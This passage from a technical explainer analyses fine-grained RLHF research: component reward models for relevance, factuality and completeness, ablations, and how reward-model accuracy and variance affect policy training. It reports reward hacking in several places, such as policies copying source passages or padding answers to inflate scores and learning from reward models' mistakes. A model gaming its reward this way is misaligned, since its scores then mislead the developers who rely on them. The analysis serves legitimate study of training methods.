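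|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Completeness | 46 | 131 | 23 | 2.77 |
| Fully supervised | Completeness | 44 | 122 | 34 | 1.13 |
| Overall reward | Completeness | 39 | 142 | 19 | 2.63 |
| Overall reward | Overall quality | 61 | 90 | 49 | 1.14 |

The gain in completeness over the overall reward is probably real, but the difference in overall preference may not be. That difference missed the usual 5% threshold, though it would have passed if the same percentages had held over about 590 of the test set's 948 questions. The paper also describes the model trained with separate rewards as more complete than the fully supervised model, but that difference could be due to chance.

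The overall comparison is still somewhat encouraging for component rewards. They showed no sign of doing worse than the baseline on overall preference, even though the baseline was trained directly on overall preferences from the same group of workers. But the baseline's reward model was barely better than guessing, so this does not show that component rewards would match a good overall reward.

Splitting the reward took no more annotation work than collecting preferences, and running three reward models instead of one added only about 1% to training time. The human work behind the component rewards comes to about 585 hours at the times per answer given earlier, compared with about 963 hours for full supervision, in which people write all 3,853 answers.

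### Three changes at once

The question-answering experiment can't isolate the effect of scoring attributes separately, because the component rewards also differ from the overall reward in two other ways. They are denser, and they come from marked errors and corrected answers instead of direct comparisons of whole answers. The tuned values of λ also differed, as did the KL weight, which was 0.3 with component rewards and 0.2 with the overall reward.

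Giving rewards more often could account for much of the gain by itself, since it helped in the toxicity experiment with only one attribute. Two experiments could test this, but Wu and colleagues ran neither. The first would keep the three reward models but add up their scores and give the total once, at the end of the answer. Any remaining advantage over the overall reward would have to come from the attributes or the labels. The second would have people rate the overall quality of each sentence, which would make rewards more frequent without splitting them into attributes.

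### Removing one reward model at a time

Wu and colleagues tested what each reward model contributes by retraining the policy with one of the three removed. The scores below are for the 500 development questions, so they differ from the test scores above. Length is the average number of tokens.

| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 43.13 | 97 |
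| All three rewards | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 44.29 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 38.52 | 179 |
| No factuality reward | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 43.61 | 94 |

Removing the relevance reward had the largest effect. Answers grew from 102 to 179 tokens as the policy copied long stretches of the passages, and many probably reached the 200-token limit. Completeness rose to 0.742, the highest value in the table, but ROUGE fell by almost six points. The relevance reward therefore matters because it keeps the other two rewards from lowering relevance, even though relevance did not improve over the starting policy.

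Factuality also fell without the relevance reward, from 0.825 to 0.771, even though the factuality reward was still in place. This can happen because the policy maximizes the total reward over the answer, while the table reports the share of sentences without errors. The longer answers contain more sentences, so at 25 tokens per sentence and a weight of 0.5, the total factuality reward would rise from about 1.3 to about 1.9 through the extra-sentence bonus described in the previous section.

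Without the factuality reward, answers shrank to 78 tokens. The policy tended to answer directly without using the passages, and it made up many of its facts. Its factuality score was 0.640, below the starting policy's 0.735.

Removing the completeness reward changed the policy least, which fits the earlier estimate that this reward contributes only about 7% of the variance. Removing the factuality reward produced the lowest completeness score. Copying from the passages raises both the factuality and completeness scores, so the factuality reward was indirectly making answers more complete.

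The paper illustrates the four versions with the question "How much does it cost to raise the Costa Concordia?", about a cruise ship that ran aground off Italy in 2012. The passages give a cost of about $2 billion for the whole disaster, including compensation, refloating, towing and scrapping, but not the cost of raising the ship alone.

- With all three rewards, the policy identified the ship, described the accident and its 32 deaths, and correctly gave $2 billion as the total cost of the disaster.
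- Without the relevance reward, it retold the salvage operation step by step and then stated the total cost twice.
- Without the factuality reward, it wrote a single sentence that gave $2 billion as the cost of raising the ship, which the passages don't support.
- Without the completeness reward, it gave the correct total but left out the accident. It also said that the ship's owner received it on 29 May 2009, which is the date for a sister ship, the Costa Pacifica.

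The last answer contains a factual error even though the factuality reward was active. One question isn't enough to establish how often this happens, but the example shows that removing a reward can lead to faults other than the kind it targets.

### What the weights control

To test whether changing the reward weights could control a model's behavior, Wu and colleagues trained policies with three different relevance weights, keeping the factuality weight at 0.5 and the completeness weight at 0.3.

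| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 48.99 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 48.72 | 110 |

As the relevance weight falls, answers become longer, more factual and more complete, but less relevant. The researchers checked 30 examples by hand and found this pattern in 24. The table also shows that the relevance reward can raise relevance well above the starting policy's 0.513 when its weight is high enough. Relevance did not improve in the main experiment because of the balance of weights chosen there.

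The paper compares three policies, trained with relevance weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, on the question of when the French joined the American Revolution. All three copied their answers almost word for word from the passages. At 0.4, the answer covers France's secret shipments from 1775, the alliance of 1778 and the later help from Spain and the Dutch. At 0.3, the policy added a sentence about Britain declaring war on France, and at 0.2 it also named the two treaties behind that declaration. In this example, lowering the relevance weight mainly made the policy copy more of the passages.

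The weights give control over the attributes, but not independently, since changing the relevance weight changed all three scores and the length. A simple length penalty might have had much the same effect, but the paper does not test one. Still, the policy with a relevance weight of 0.3 scored higher on all three attributes than the policy trained with the overall reward, so at least by these scores, the component rewards did more than trade one attribute for another.

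The relevance and completeness rewards also conflicted during training. The relevance reward rose quickly for about 250 steps and then declined, while the completeness reward fell at first and then rose. Factuality improved throughout. Wu and colleagues report that the two competing rewards eventually reached a balance. Much of the conflict concerns background information, which is also where the relevance model made its mistakes. Some of the measured trade-off may therefore come from the relevance model penalizing useful background, and a more accurate model might reduce it.

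### Later work on the same data

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* applies the released reward models to LLaMA-7B with a method called multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO). Ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) skips reinforcement learning and trains the policy directly on ranked pairs. MODPO adds the attribute scores to the comparison formula. If A is the answer people preferred and B the one they rejected, the formula with one attribute is

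P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = [β(g_A − g_B) − (1 − w)(r_A − r_B)] / w

Here g is the log of an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model, r is the attribute score, and w is the weight on overall preference. Training adjusts the policy to raise the predicted probability that people prefer answer A, the one they chose, to answer B. If A has a lower relevance score than B, r_A − r_B is negative, which already raises that probability, so training moves the policy less toward A.

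The experiments paired overall preference with one attribute at a time, using weights (w) from 0.1 to 1. Giving more weight to an attribute did not significantly lower the overall preference score. More weight on relevance reduced redundant material, and more weight on factuality reduced unsupported claims. When factuality or completeness had a high weight, the policy sometimes learned to copy the passages. Copying satisfies both of these attributes, so a three-objective task that included both would in effect have only two objectives. A further experiment with three objectives therefore replaced completeness with overall preference.

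These results fit the 2023 pattern, in which factuality and completeness rise together and relevance conflicts with both. They extend the pattern to a larger policy but not to human judgments, because the same reward models scored the attributes in both training and evaluation.

*ALaRM* (2024) reuses the dataset, T5-large and the three reward models, and finds that the component rewards are partly inconsistent with an overall reward. *Bone Soups* tests all three pairings of the attributes, and *Merge and Guide* (2025) uses the same reward models to develop ways to control the balance between objectives. Because these studies share the reward models released in 2023, they don't provide independent evidence of how much of the conflict comes from errors in those models.

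## Which relevance, factuality and completeness models trained the best language models

Chen and colleagues tested whether a more accurate reward model trains a better language model. They trained three sizes of T5 on the QA-FEEDBACK questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness saved at different stages of their own training. They report that, for every attribute and T5 size, the best language model was trained with a moderately accurate reward model, not the most accurate one. They call this the accuracy paradox.

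The experiment is too weak to justify choosing a less accurate reward model. Its listed settings include only one random seed, the judges were often wrong, and the reward models differed in more than accuracy. Later work on larger models supports the narrower claim that accuracy alone poorly predicts which reward model will train the best policy.

### Reward models saved partway through training

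The policies were T5-small, T5-base and T5-large, which have roughly 60, 220 and 770 million parameters. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each one on example answers and then trained it with PPO, using the settings of Wu and colleagues. The reward models were again versions of Longformer-base. The earliest checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) had trained for only 2 steps.

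| | Training steps | Accuracy | Accuracy with no skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 2–1,256 | 64–77% | 68% |
| Relevance | 2–2,852 | 49–69% | 52% |
| Completeness | 30–5,730 | 44–70% | 50% |

The last column repeats the earlier baselines, which are always answering "no error" for the two classifiers and guessing for completeness. The weakest checkpoints were no better than these baselines. The paper gives no figure for "moderate", but the middle of the factuality range is about 70%, only two points better than always answering "no error".

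Three other reward models, one per attribute, scored the trained policies. The paper plots these scores as three-dimensional surfaces against the accuracy and number of training steps of the reward model used in training. The effects of accuracy and training steps are hard to separate, because each checkpoint has only one value of each and accuracy mostly rises with training. Two checkpoints with the same moderate accuracy can also have different faults, since one from before accuracy peaks has not learned enough, while one from after the peak may have started to memorize its training data.

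### One reward or three

The paper doesn't state whether each policy was trained on one attribute or on all three. It describes relevance, factuality and completeness as separate tasks, each with its own best reward model, judge and KL divergence curve, which suggests that each policy had one reward. But its settings list all three rewards together, with the same weights as in 2023, which would also fit a design in which one reward model varied while the other two stayed fixed. Separate training is still the more natural reading.

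Training on completeness alone encourages copying, and training on relevance alone encourages very short answers. The policy that Wu and colleagues trained without a relevance reward mostly copied, yet a completeness judge would have scored it highest. Chen and colleagues report neither answer lengths nor human ratings, so these shortcuts could have influenced which reward model ranked first.

If the policies were trained on all three rewards, changing the factuality model would also have affected relevance and completeness, but the paper reports each attribute only for the reward model that targets it. Whether or not they were, the experiment can't show which set of three reward models would produce the best answers overall.

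### How the best reward model differed from the most accurate one

For each attribute, Chen and colleagues compared the reward model that trained the best policy with the most accurate one, using the rewards given during training and how far the policy moved from its starting point. The table shows how the best-performing reward model differed from the most accurate one when training T5-small. The paper describes similar trends for the two larger policies.

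| | Mean reward | Variance of rewards | Mean KL divergence | Variance of KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Higher | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Factuality | Higher | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Completeness | Lower | Higher | Higher | Higher |

No column has the same entry in all three rows, so the results don't support a general rule such as "choose the reward model with the higher average score".

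The paper is also inconsistent about factuality. In its results paragraph, the best factuality model's rewards are less variable than those of the most accurate model, but in the analysis that follows they are "higher and more varied". The table follows the results paragraph because that paragraph is a direct description of the plotted rewards.

Arithmetic also favors the results paragraph. The earlier variance formula for a reward of +w or −w can also be written as

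variance = w² − mean²

For factuality, w is 0.5. If the share of "no error" verdicts rises from 75% to 82%, the mean rises from 0.25 to 0.32 and the variance falls from about 0.19 to 0.15. As long as most verdicts are "no error", a higher mean comes with less variance. Relevance verdicts are closer to evenly split. If the share rises from 35% to 45%, the mean rises from −0.09 to −0.03 and the variance rises from 0.082 to 0.089. A higher share of "no error" verdicts could explain the opposite patterns for relevance and factuality. These calculations are for single verdicts, and the paper's plots may combine many of them.

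A higher share of "no error" verdicts may mean either that the policy has improved or that the reward model is more lenient. The reward curves alone can't distinguish the two, because both affect the score level.

The average reward is even less meaningful for completeness. If Chen and colleagues rescaled every checkpoint's scores with the one mean and standard deviation in their settings, a checkpoint that gave every answer a raw score 4 points lower would have a mean reward about 0.14 lower, even if it ranked the answers identically. Chen and colleagues interpret the lower average as a "conservative strategy" that encourages thorough answers, but it could be a harmless shift in the scores.

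The scale of the completeness scores matters more. If a checkpoint's scores are more spread out, the KL penalty is weaker relative to them, so the policy would tend to move further from its starting point. The best completeness model's scores had more variance, and the policy trained with it had a higher KL divergence, which is consistent with this. The model might therefore have succeeded because its reward was stronger, and a developer could also strengthen the most accurate model's reward by raising its weight.

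The variance in these plots also seems to differ from reward variance, which measures how much the rewards for one policy's answers to a single prompt vary. Chen and colleagues plot the reward at each training step beside its mean and variance, so they appear to have calculated the variance over the whole run. If the average reward climbed steadily from 0 to 0.6, the climb alone would produce a variance of 0.03, even if all answers to the same prompt scored the same at each step. These results are therefore weak evidence for the theory that reward variance speeds up learning.

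### What overfitting would explain

Chen and colleagues attribute the paradox to overfitting. They suggest that highly accurate reward models make the policy generalize poorly, while moderately accurate ones keep training balanced. Overfitting could occur in the reward model or in the policy, but neither explanation fits all the results.

A reward model overfits when it memorizes its training data, which normally lowers its accuracy on new answers. But Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on test sets, so memorization had harmed the most accurate checkpoint least. The overfitting explanation therefore requires that checkpoint to be more accurate on the test answers but less accurate on the answers that the policy writes later in training. That is possible, because the human annotations cover only answers from the original T5-large policy, and a trained policy writes differently. Measuring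 each checkpoint's accuracy on the trained policies' answers would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report this.

Long training can also make a classifier overconfident. That shouldn't matter for relevance or factuality, because the reward depends only on the verdict, not on the model's confidence. It could matter for completeness, where the reward is the raw score.

Reward hacking usually moves a policy far from its starting point, so if the policies had overfit to the most accurate reward models, those models should have produced the higher KL divergence. This happened only for relevance. For factuality and completeness, the best policy moved further on average than the policy trained with the most accurate reward model. A simpler explanation for those two attributes is that the most accurate reward model changed the policy too little.

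The paper describes the low KL divergence for relevance as stability and the high KL divergence for completeness as flexibility. Because these explanations fit both low and high divergence, they can't be used to predict which reward model will work best on a new task.

Chen and colleagues also stopped training whenever KL divergence passed 20, so a run could end early if its reward model moved the policy quickly. They don't report which runs stopped this way.

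### How far the judges and the single seed limit the result

The judges' accuracies (69.6% to 77.8%) and F1 scores are identical to those Wu and colleagues published for their reward models, so the judges are almost certainly the same models. They share an architecture and training data with the checkpoints under test, although Chen and colleagues call them independent.

If error rates are like those in the 2023 training data, the published scores imply that the relevance judge passes about 70% of good sub-sentences and 31% of bad ones. If one policy were truly 10 percentage points better than another, their pass rates would differ by only about 4 points. The factuality judge passes about 81% of good sentences and 28% of bad ones, so the same true gap would produce a difference of about 5 points. Noise in PPO training can easily hide such small differences. These estimates assume that each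 judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both policies' answers.

The judges were probably biased too, but their bias should have favored the most accurate checkpoints. With the decimals dropped, the judges' accuracies are 69%, 77% and 70%, which match the top of each checkpoint range, so the most accurate checkpoint may have been the judge itself or a close copy. In that case, a policy trained on it would have been optimized directly for the test score, and exploiting the checkpoint's errors would have raised that score. If the policy still lost, the likely cause is something in the training run, such as too weak a reward or bad luck, rather than the reward model's inaccuracy.

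The results may well be due to chance. Chen and colleagues list a single random seed, 42, and their surfaces have no error bars, whereas Wu and colleagues averaged their scores over three runs. Chen and colleagues also tested each policy at intervals and plotted the top performers, which tends to select scores that are high partly by chance.

If ten reward model checkpoints were equally good for training, the most accurate one would produce the best language model only 10% of the time. The experiment has nine combinations of attribute and policy size. If these were independent, the most accurate checkpoint would miss first place in all nine about 39% of the time. The real combinations share checkpoints and judges, which makes missing all nine even more likely. Ten is only an illustration, since the paper gives ranges instead of a full list of checkpoints. Very weak checkpoints would presumably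 do worse than the rest, so the one that came first by chance would usually have moderate or high accuracy. The apparent paradox could therefore arise even if accuracy helps up to a point and then makes little difference.

The accuracies are also uncertain. If they come from the 500 annotated development questions, the factuality accuracy is based on roughly 900 sentences, judging by the rate in the training data. An accuracy near 75% would then have a margin of error of about 3 points either way, which is large when the whole range above the no-skill baseline is only 9 points.

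A more convincing test would repeat every run with several seeds, put the completeness scores on a common scale and have people judge the final answers. It would also vary the reward models' accuracy while keeping their training time fixed, for example by training them for the same number of steps on labels with different amounts of deliberate error.

### Evidence from larger models

Razin and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily train better language models. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that measures how often reward models pick the better answer, describes accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good results in RLHF. Its scores predicted results well for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model selects one. They predicted results less reliably for PPO training, where the training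 setup also mattered. The paper therefore recommends that developers reuse the recipe behind a top-scoring reward model instead of the finished model.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters by training the same 7-billion-parameter policy with each. The largest gave the best results on ArenaHard, a test of answers to difficult user requests, even after adjusting for style, which runs against the idea that moderate reward models are best. It also raised accuracy on AIME25, a mathematics competition, by about 3% compared with the smallest. With the 7B reward model, the policy tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B model. However, a higher RewardBench score did not always mean a better policy, and resistance to reward hacking mattered more.

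*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of whether more accurate reward models train better language models. Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, and averaged three runs per pairing. They used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as a proxy for the true quality of an answer. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in the language model trained with it stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They found similar trends with a second set of prompts, with another proxy for true quality, and with a GPT model as judge.

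These results only partly support Chen and colleagues. The weak correlation means accuracy predicts little, but it doesn't show that performance peaks at moderate accuracy. With only 13 reward models, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.56, positive or negative, 5% of the time, so these data can't rule out a moderate benefit from accuracy.

Shang and colleagues explain how a less accurate reward model could train a better policy. In their simplified mathematical model, the push toward an answer is its current probability multiplied by its advantage. Training can therefore push the policy more strongly toward a common, mediocre answer than toward a rare, excellent one.

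For example, suppose the excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, the mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. The push toward an answer is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. This is 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the excellent one, about 26 times smaller. The policy first settles on the mediocre answer and may stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.98 and only the excellent answer has a positive advantage, so the error speeds up learning even though it makes the reward model less accurate.

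This could happen with any of the three attributes. If a completeness model gives high scores to answers with most of the needed facts, the policy might stop improving at that point, while a less accurate model that scores those answers lower might lead to further improvement. But the effect depends on which errors a reward model makes. There is no reason to expect most errors to fall on mediocre answers, so lowering accuracy in general wouldn't reliably help.

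Shang and colleagues also tried an adjusted accuracy measure that ignores a wrong ranking when the worse answer still scores below the policy's average, because training wouldn't push the policy toward that answer. This measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement also stayed below 0.4.

A second possible explanation is that reward models score equally good answers differently. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the accuracy paradox and argues that the usual accuracy tests overlook these ties in quality. It separately measures discriminative ability, which is how often a reward model scores a better answer higher, and specificity, which is how often it gives equally good answers the same score, within a small tolerance. A reward model can rank every unequal pair correctly and still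 have low specificity. The policy can then learn whatever irrelevant feature caused the scores to differ.

One example is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". A popular reward model, Skywork V1, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Both answers are correct, but Farah scored slightly below Jack Sock, who won nothing that year. Across the full set of names, with a tolerance of 3 points, the model's discriminative ability was 83% and its specificity only 25%.

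To reduce the problem, Viswanathan and colleagues run the reward model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off to estimate how uncertain each score is. They then group answers whose scores are too close to tell apart and give each group a single reward. On tests of instruction following and mathematics, policies trained on the grouped rewards were never significantly worse than those trained on the raw scores, and often much better.

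Ties are especially relevant to completeness, because Wu and colleagues apparently dropped more than half of the possible pairs as ties. If Chen and colleagues tested on similar pairs, their accuracy figures don't measure how a checkpoint scores equally complete answers. A checkpoint could get better at ranking unequal answers while giving equally complete ones more widely different scores, and its measured accuracy would still rise. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have tested this or repeated the experiment with all three attributes on a current language model. The studies on larger models all used rewards for overall quality.

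## Why a reward model's spread of scores affects learning

Accuracy predicts so little partly because it doesn't measure how far apart a reward model scores the answers. Razin and colleagues proved that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them correctly. Their experiments, on policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, show that reward variance predicts how fast a policy raises its reward. Variance is a weaker predictor of whether the answers get better, because that also requires an accurate reward.

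### The same ranking with a different spread

For a prompt x and a reward model r, reward variance is

Var = E[(r(x, y) − m)²] = ½ × E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

Here y and y′ are two answers drawn independently from the policy, E is the average over these draws, and m is the policy's average reward on the prompt. In the second form, reward variance is half the average squared gap between the two answers' scores, whereas accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap.

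Suppose a policy writes four answers with equal probability, and two reward models rank them identically.

| Reward model | A | B | C | D | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.515 | 0.000125 |
| Wide | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.085 |

Both models have the same accuracy, whatever the correct order of the answers is, but the wide model's variance is 680 times the narrow model's. Answer D has an advantage of 0.4 under the wide model and only 0.015 under the narrow one.

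### Why similar scores produce a small update

Training changes the policy's weights in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, which is called the gradient. For one prompt, the gradient is

E[(r(x, y) − m) × ∇ log π(y | x)]

The first factor is the answer's advantage. The second is the change in the weights that would make the answer more likely, where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes it. Language models convert their raw outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which limits the size of the second factor as long as the raw outputs don't respond too sharply to the weights. If every likely answer has an advantage near zero, the average is near zero. A rare answer with a large advantage changes the average very little, because its contribution is proportional to its probability.

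Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the gradient's length is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards raised to the power 2/3. The bound does not depend on the average reward, so a policy whose answers to a question are all equally bad gets as little signal as one whose answers are all equally good.

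The same result holds for PPO at the start of each round of updates. Adam, the usual optimizer, doesn't solve the problem because it rescales the update for a whole batch of prompts, so prompts with low variance still contribute little compared with the others. In tests with GPT-2 and T5-base, two small, old models, three of seven datasets had many prompts with low rewards and almost no spread, and reinforcement learning had little effect on those prompts.

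### What the theorems prove

Razin and colleagues turned the small gradient into a minimum training time. To raise the average reward on a prompt by a chosen amount, training must last at least

t ≥ C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The variance is averaged over the training prompts and measured on the starting policy. C depends on the size of the improvement, the maximum length of an answer, the weight of the KL penalty, and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights. The bound applies to any measure of improvement, including true quality. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small at the start and also limits how fast it can change. The second part is needed because a small gradient could otherwise grow quickly once training began.

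In the four-answer example, the lower bound on the time needed is 680^(1/3), or about 8.8, times larger for the narrow model. Either model could need far longer than its bound, so the ratio of the actual times could be quite different.

If the narrow scores were an exact rescaling of the wide ones, training on them with a fixed step size and no KL penalty would take about 26 times as long, which is the ratio of their standard deviations. The bound is weaker for long answers because C shrinks with the square of the maximum length.

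This theorem covers ordinary language models, but it assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. Two further theorems also assume a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every complete answer to every prompt. Making one answer more likely then doesn't make similar answers more likely, which is unrealistic for a language model.

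Under that assumption, for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that improves true quality arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. The accurate model ranks all the answers correctly but gives them scores that are very close together. The inaccurate model gives a high score to one good answer and low scores to all the others, which it ranks in the wrong order.

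The proof shows that such reward models exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. Razin and colleagues stress that accuracy is still desirable, since it usually makes reward hacking less likely. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, where only the ranking matters.

The last theorem shows that the better reward model depends on the policy being trained. For example, if P and Q are both good answers, one reward model might reward only P and another only Q. A policy that often writes P and almost never writes Q learns quickly from the first model and hardly at all from the second. The second model is better for a policy that often writes Q and almost never writes P, even if both policies start with the same average quality.

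The variance of the wide model's scores in the table also depends on the policy. If a policy writes answer A 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the variance falls from 0.085 to about 0.0095, although no score has changed.

### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used several reward models to train Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. ArmoRM again stood in for true quality. They used it to relabel the preferences in UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts and ranked answers. They then trained reward models on 80% of the data and Pythia on prompts from the rest.

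Five reward models differed in the source of their training pairs. On-policy pairs are answers written by the starting policy, and off-policy pairs are UltraFeedback's own answers, which other models wrote. The five training mixtures contained 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% on-policy pairs. A sixth reward model was artificial. It used ArmoRM's scores but multiplied them by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of answers to each prompt but removes nearly all the spread on those prompts.

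Before comparing variances, they put all the reward models on one scale. The starting policy wrote 10 answers to each of 500 prompts, and they rescaled each model's 5,000 scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The total variance is then 1, so each figure below is roughly the share that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which don't help the policy choose between answers.

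| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The experiment used REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. There were two answers per prompt, so an answer's advantage was its own score minus the other's. Unlike GRPO, RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the spread of the scores affects the size of the update.

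The artificial model improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, one of the learned reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models leveled off sooner, and reward hacking could start to lower true quality. Accurate reward models also typically reached a given level of true quality with a smaller KL divergence.

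The next table shows how each property correlates with the gain after one epoch, in both the training reward and the true reward. The combined measure averages reward variance with accuracy on both kinds of pairs.

| Property | Gain in training reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.982 | 0.834 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.762 | −0.283 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.933 | −0.507 |
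| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.676 | 0.940 |

The published rank correlations are consistent with a sample of only six reward models, the five trained ones and the artificial one. With six points, a correlation of 0.834 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be very strong or almost absent.

The negative correlations for on-policy accuracy come from the artificial model. The five trained models rank in the same order on variance and on-policy accuracy, so their results can't show which of the two mattered. Only the artificial model separates them, but it is an extreme case. Its variance is almost zero on half of the prompts, so it must be about 0.22 on the other half, close to ArmoRM's 0.256. The slow progress with this model mostly shows the effect of having no usable signal on half of the training prompts.

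Four repeats with the smaller Pythia-1B gave weaker results. These runs varied the data used to fine-tune the starting policy, the model that stood in for true quality, and the method of putting scores on one scale. Variance still correlated well with the gain in training reward (0.66 to 0.94), but only at 0.26 to 0.41 with the gain in true quality. On-policy accuracy predicted the gain in true quality about as well, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.42. The combined measure's correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.89 and were higher than those of variance alone in every repeat. The evidence that variance speeds up gains in training reward is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves the answers.

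### High variance from an inaccurate reward model

A second set of experiments used four public reward models and six starting policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The table shows the gain in true reward for three of the policies, along with each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The middle policy is a Llama base model that Razin and colleagues fine-tuned, and the last is Meta's instruction-tuned version.

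| Reward model | RewardBench | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Of the four reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies, and training with it raised its own reward the most. But it was also the least accurate, with on-policy accuracy of 64% to 68%, and it produced the smallest gain in true reward for four policies and the second smallest for the other two. High variance made the policies learn quickly, but much of what they learned came from the reward model's mistakes. Training Llama-3.2-1B, for example, raised RM-Gemma-2B's score by 0.898 but true reward by only 0.274.

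The best reward model also depended on the policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly best for the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and worst for the instruction-tuned version, although the two have the same architecture. The variance of its scores was 0.600 for the fine-tuned policy and 0.299 for the instruction-tuned one. The training method matters too. With GRPO instead of RLOO, all four reward models gave the fine-tuned Llama policy nearly the same gain in true reward, between 0.274 and 0.290.

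### Relevance, factuality and completeness

Chen and colleagues' results fit the theory for relevance and completeness but not for factuality. Their best factuality model was less accurate and gave less variable rewards than the most accurate one, although higher accuracy and more variable rewards should both have helped.

That is only weak evidence against the theory, since their plots don't seem to show the variance within one question, which can be much smaller than the variance across the dataset. Suppose a factuality model passes every sentence on half of the questions and fails every sentence on the other half. Its verdicts vary as much as they can across the dataset, but all sentences on the same question get the same verdict, so the verdicts give the policy no information about which are better.

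Even within one question, a classifier's variance can come from errors. Suppose 90% of a policy's sentences on some question are true, and each sentence earns a reward of +0.5 if the model judges it true and −0.5 if not. A perfect factuality model's rewards have a variance of 0.09. A model that makes random errors on 20% of sentences judges 74% of them true, and its variance rises to 0.19. But the average difference in reward between a true and a false sentence falls from 1 to 0.6, so the noisier model gives a weaker training signal despite having about twice the variance. This doesn't explain the factuality result, where the less variable model was also less accurate, but it shows that variance alone is a poor basis for choosing a factuality model.

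Comparing the raw variances of two attributes' scores doesn't show how much more informative one is than the other, because each score has its own scale. Before rescaling, the completeness scores of Wu and colleagues had a variance of about 69, while a relevance verdict of +1 or −1 can't have a variance above 1.

A fair comparison would follow the Pythia experiment by having one policy answer the same questions several times, dividing each reward model's scores by their overall standard deviation, and averaging the within-question variance across all questions. Chen and colleagues don't report this figure for any attribute.

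The variance of a reward model's scores should be measured on answers from the policy that is about to be trained. A stronger policy than T5-large might rarely repeat itself or go off topic, and the relevance model would then give most of the policy's answers similar scores. The variance can also shrink during training as the policy learns to avoid the faults that a reward model detects.

Separate rewards may have an advantage here. Razin and colleagues suggest that using several reward models lowers the risk of having too little variance, since answers that tie on one score may differ on another. For component rewards, this depends on whether the attributes conflict. The variance of a sum is

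Var(a + b) = Var(a) + Var(b) + 2 Cov(a, b)

where the covariance, Cov, is negative if one reward tends to be high when the other is low. Two rewards that each have a variance of 0.09 give a total of 0.18 if they are unrelated, but only 0.09 if their correlation is −0.5. Relevance and completeness often pull in opposite directions, so adding them can cancel part of the signal that each provides alone.

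### What variance fails to predict

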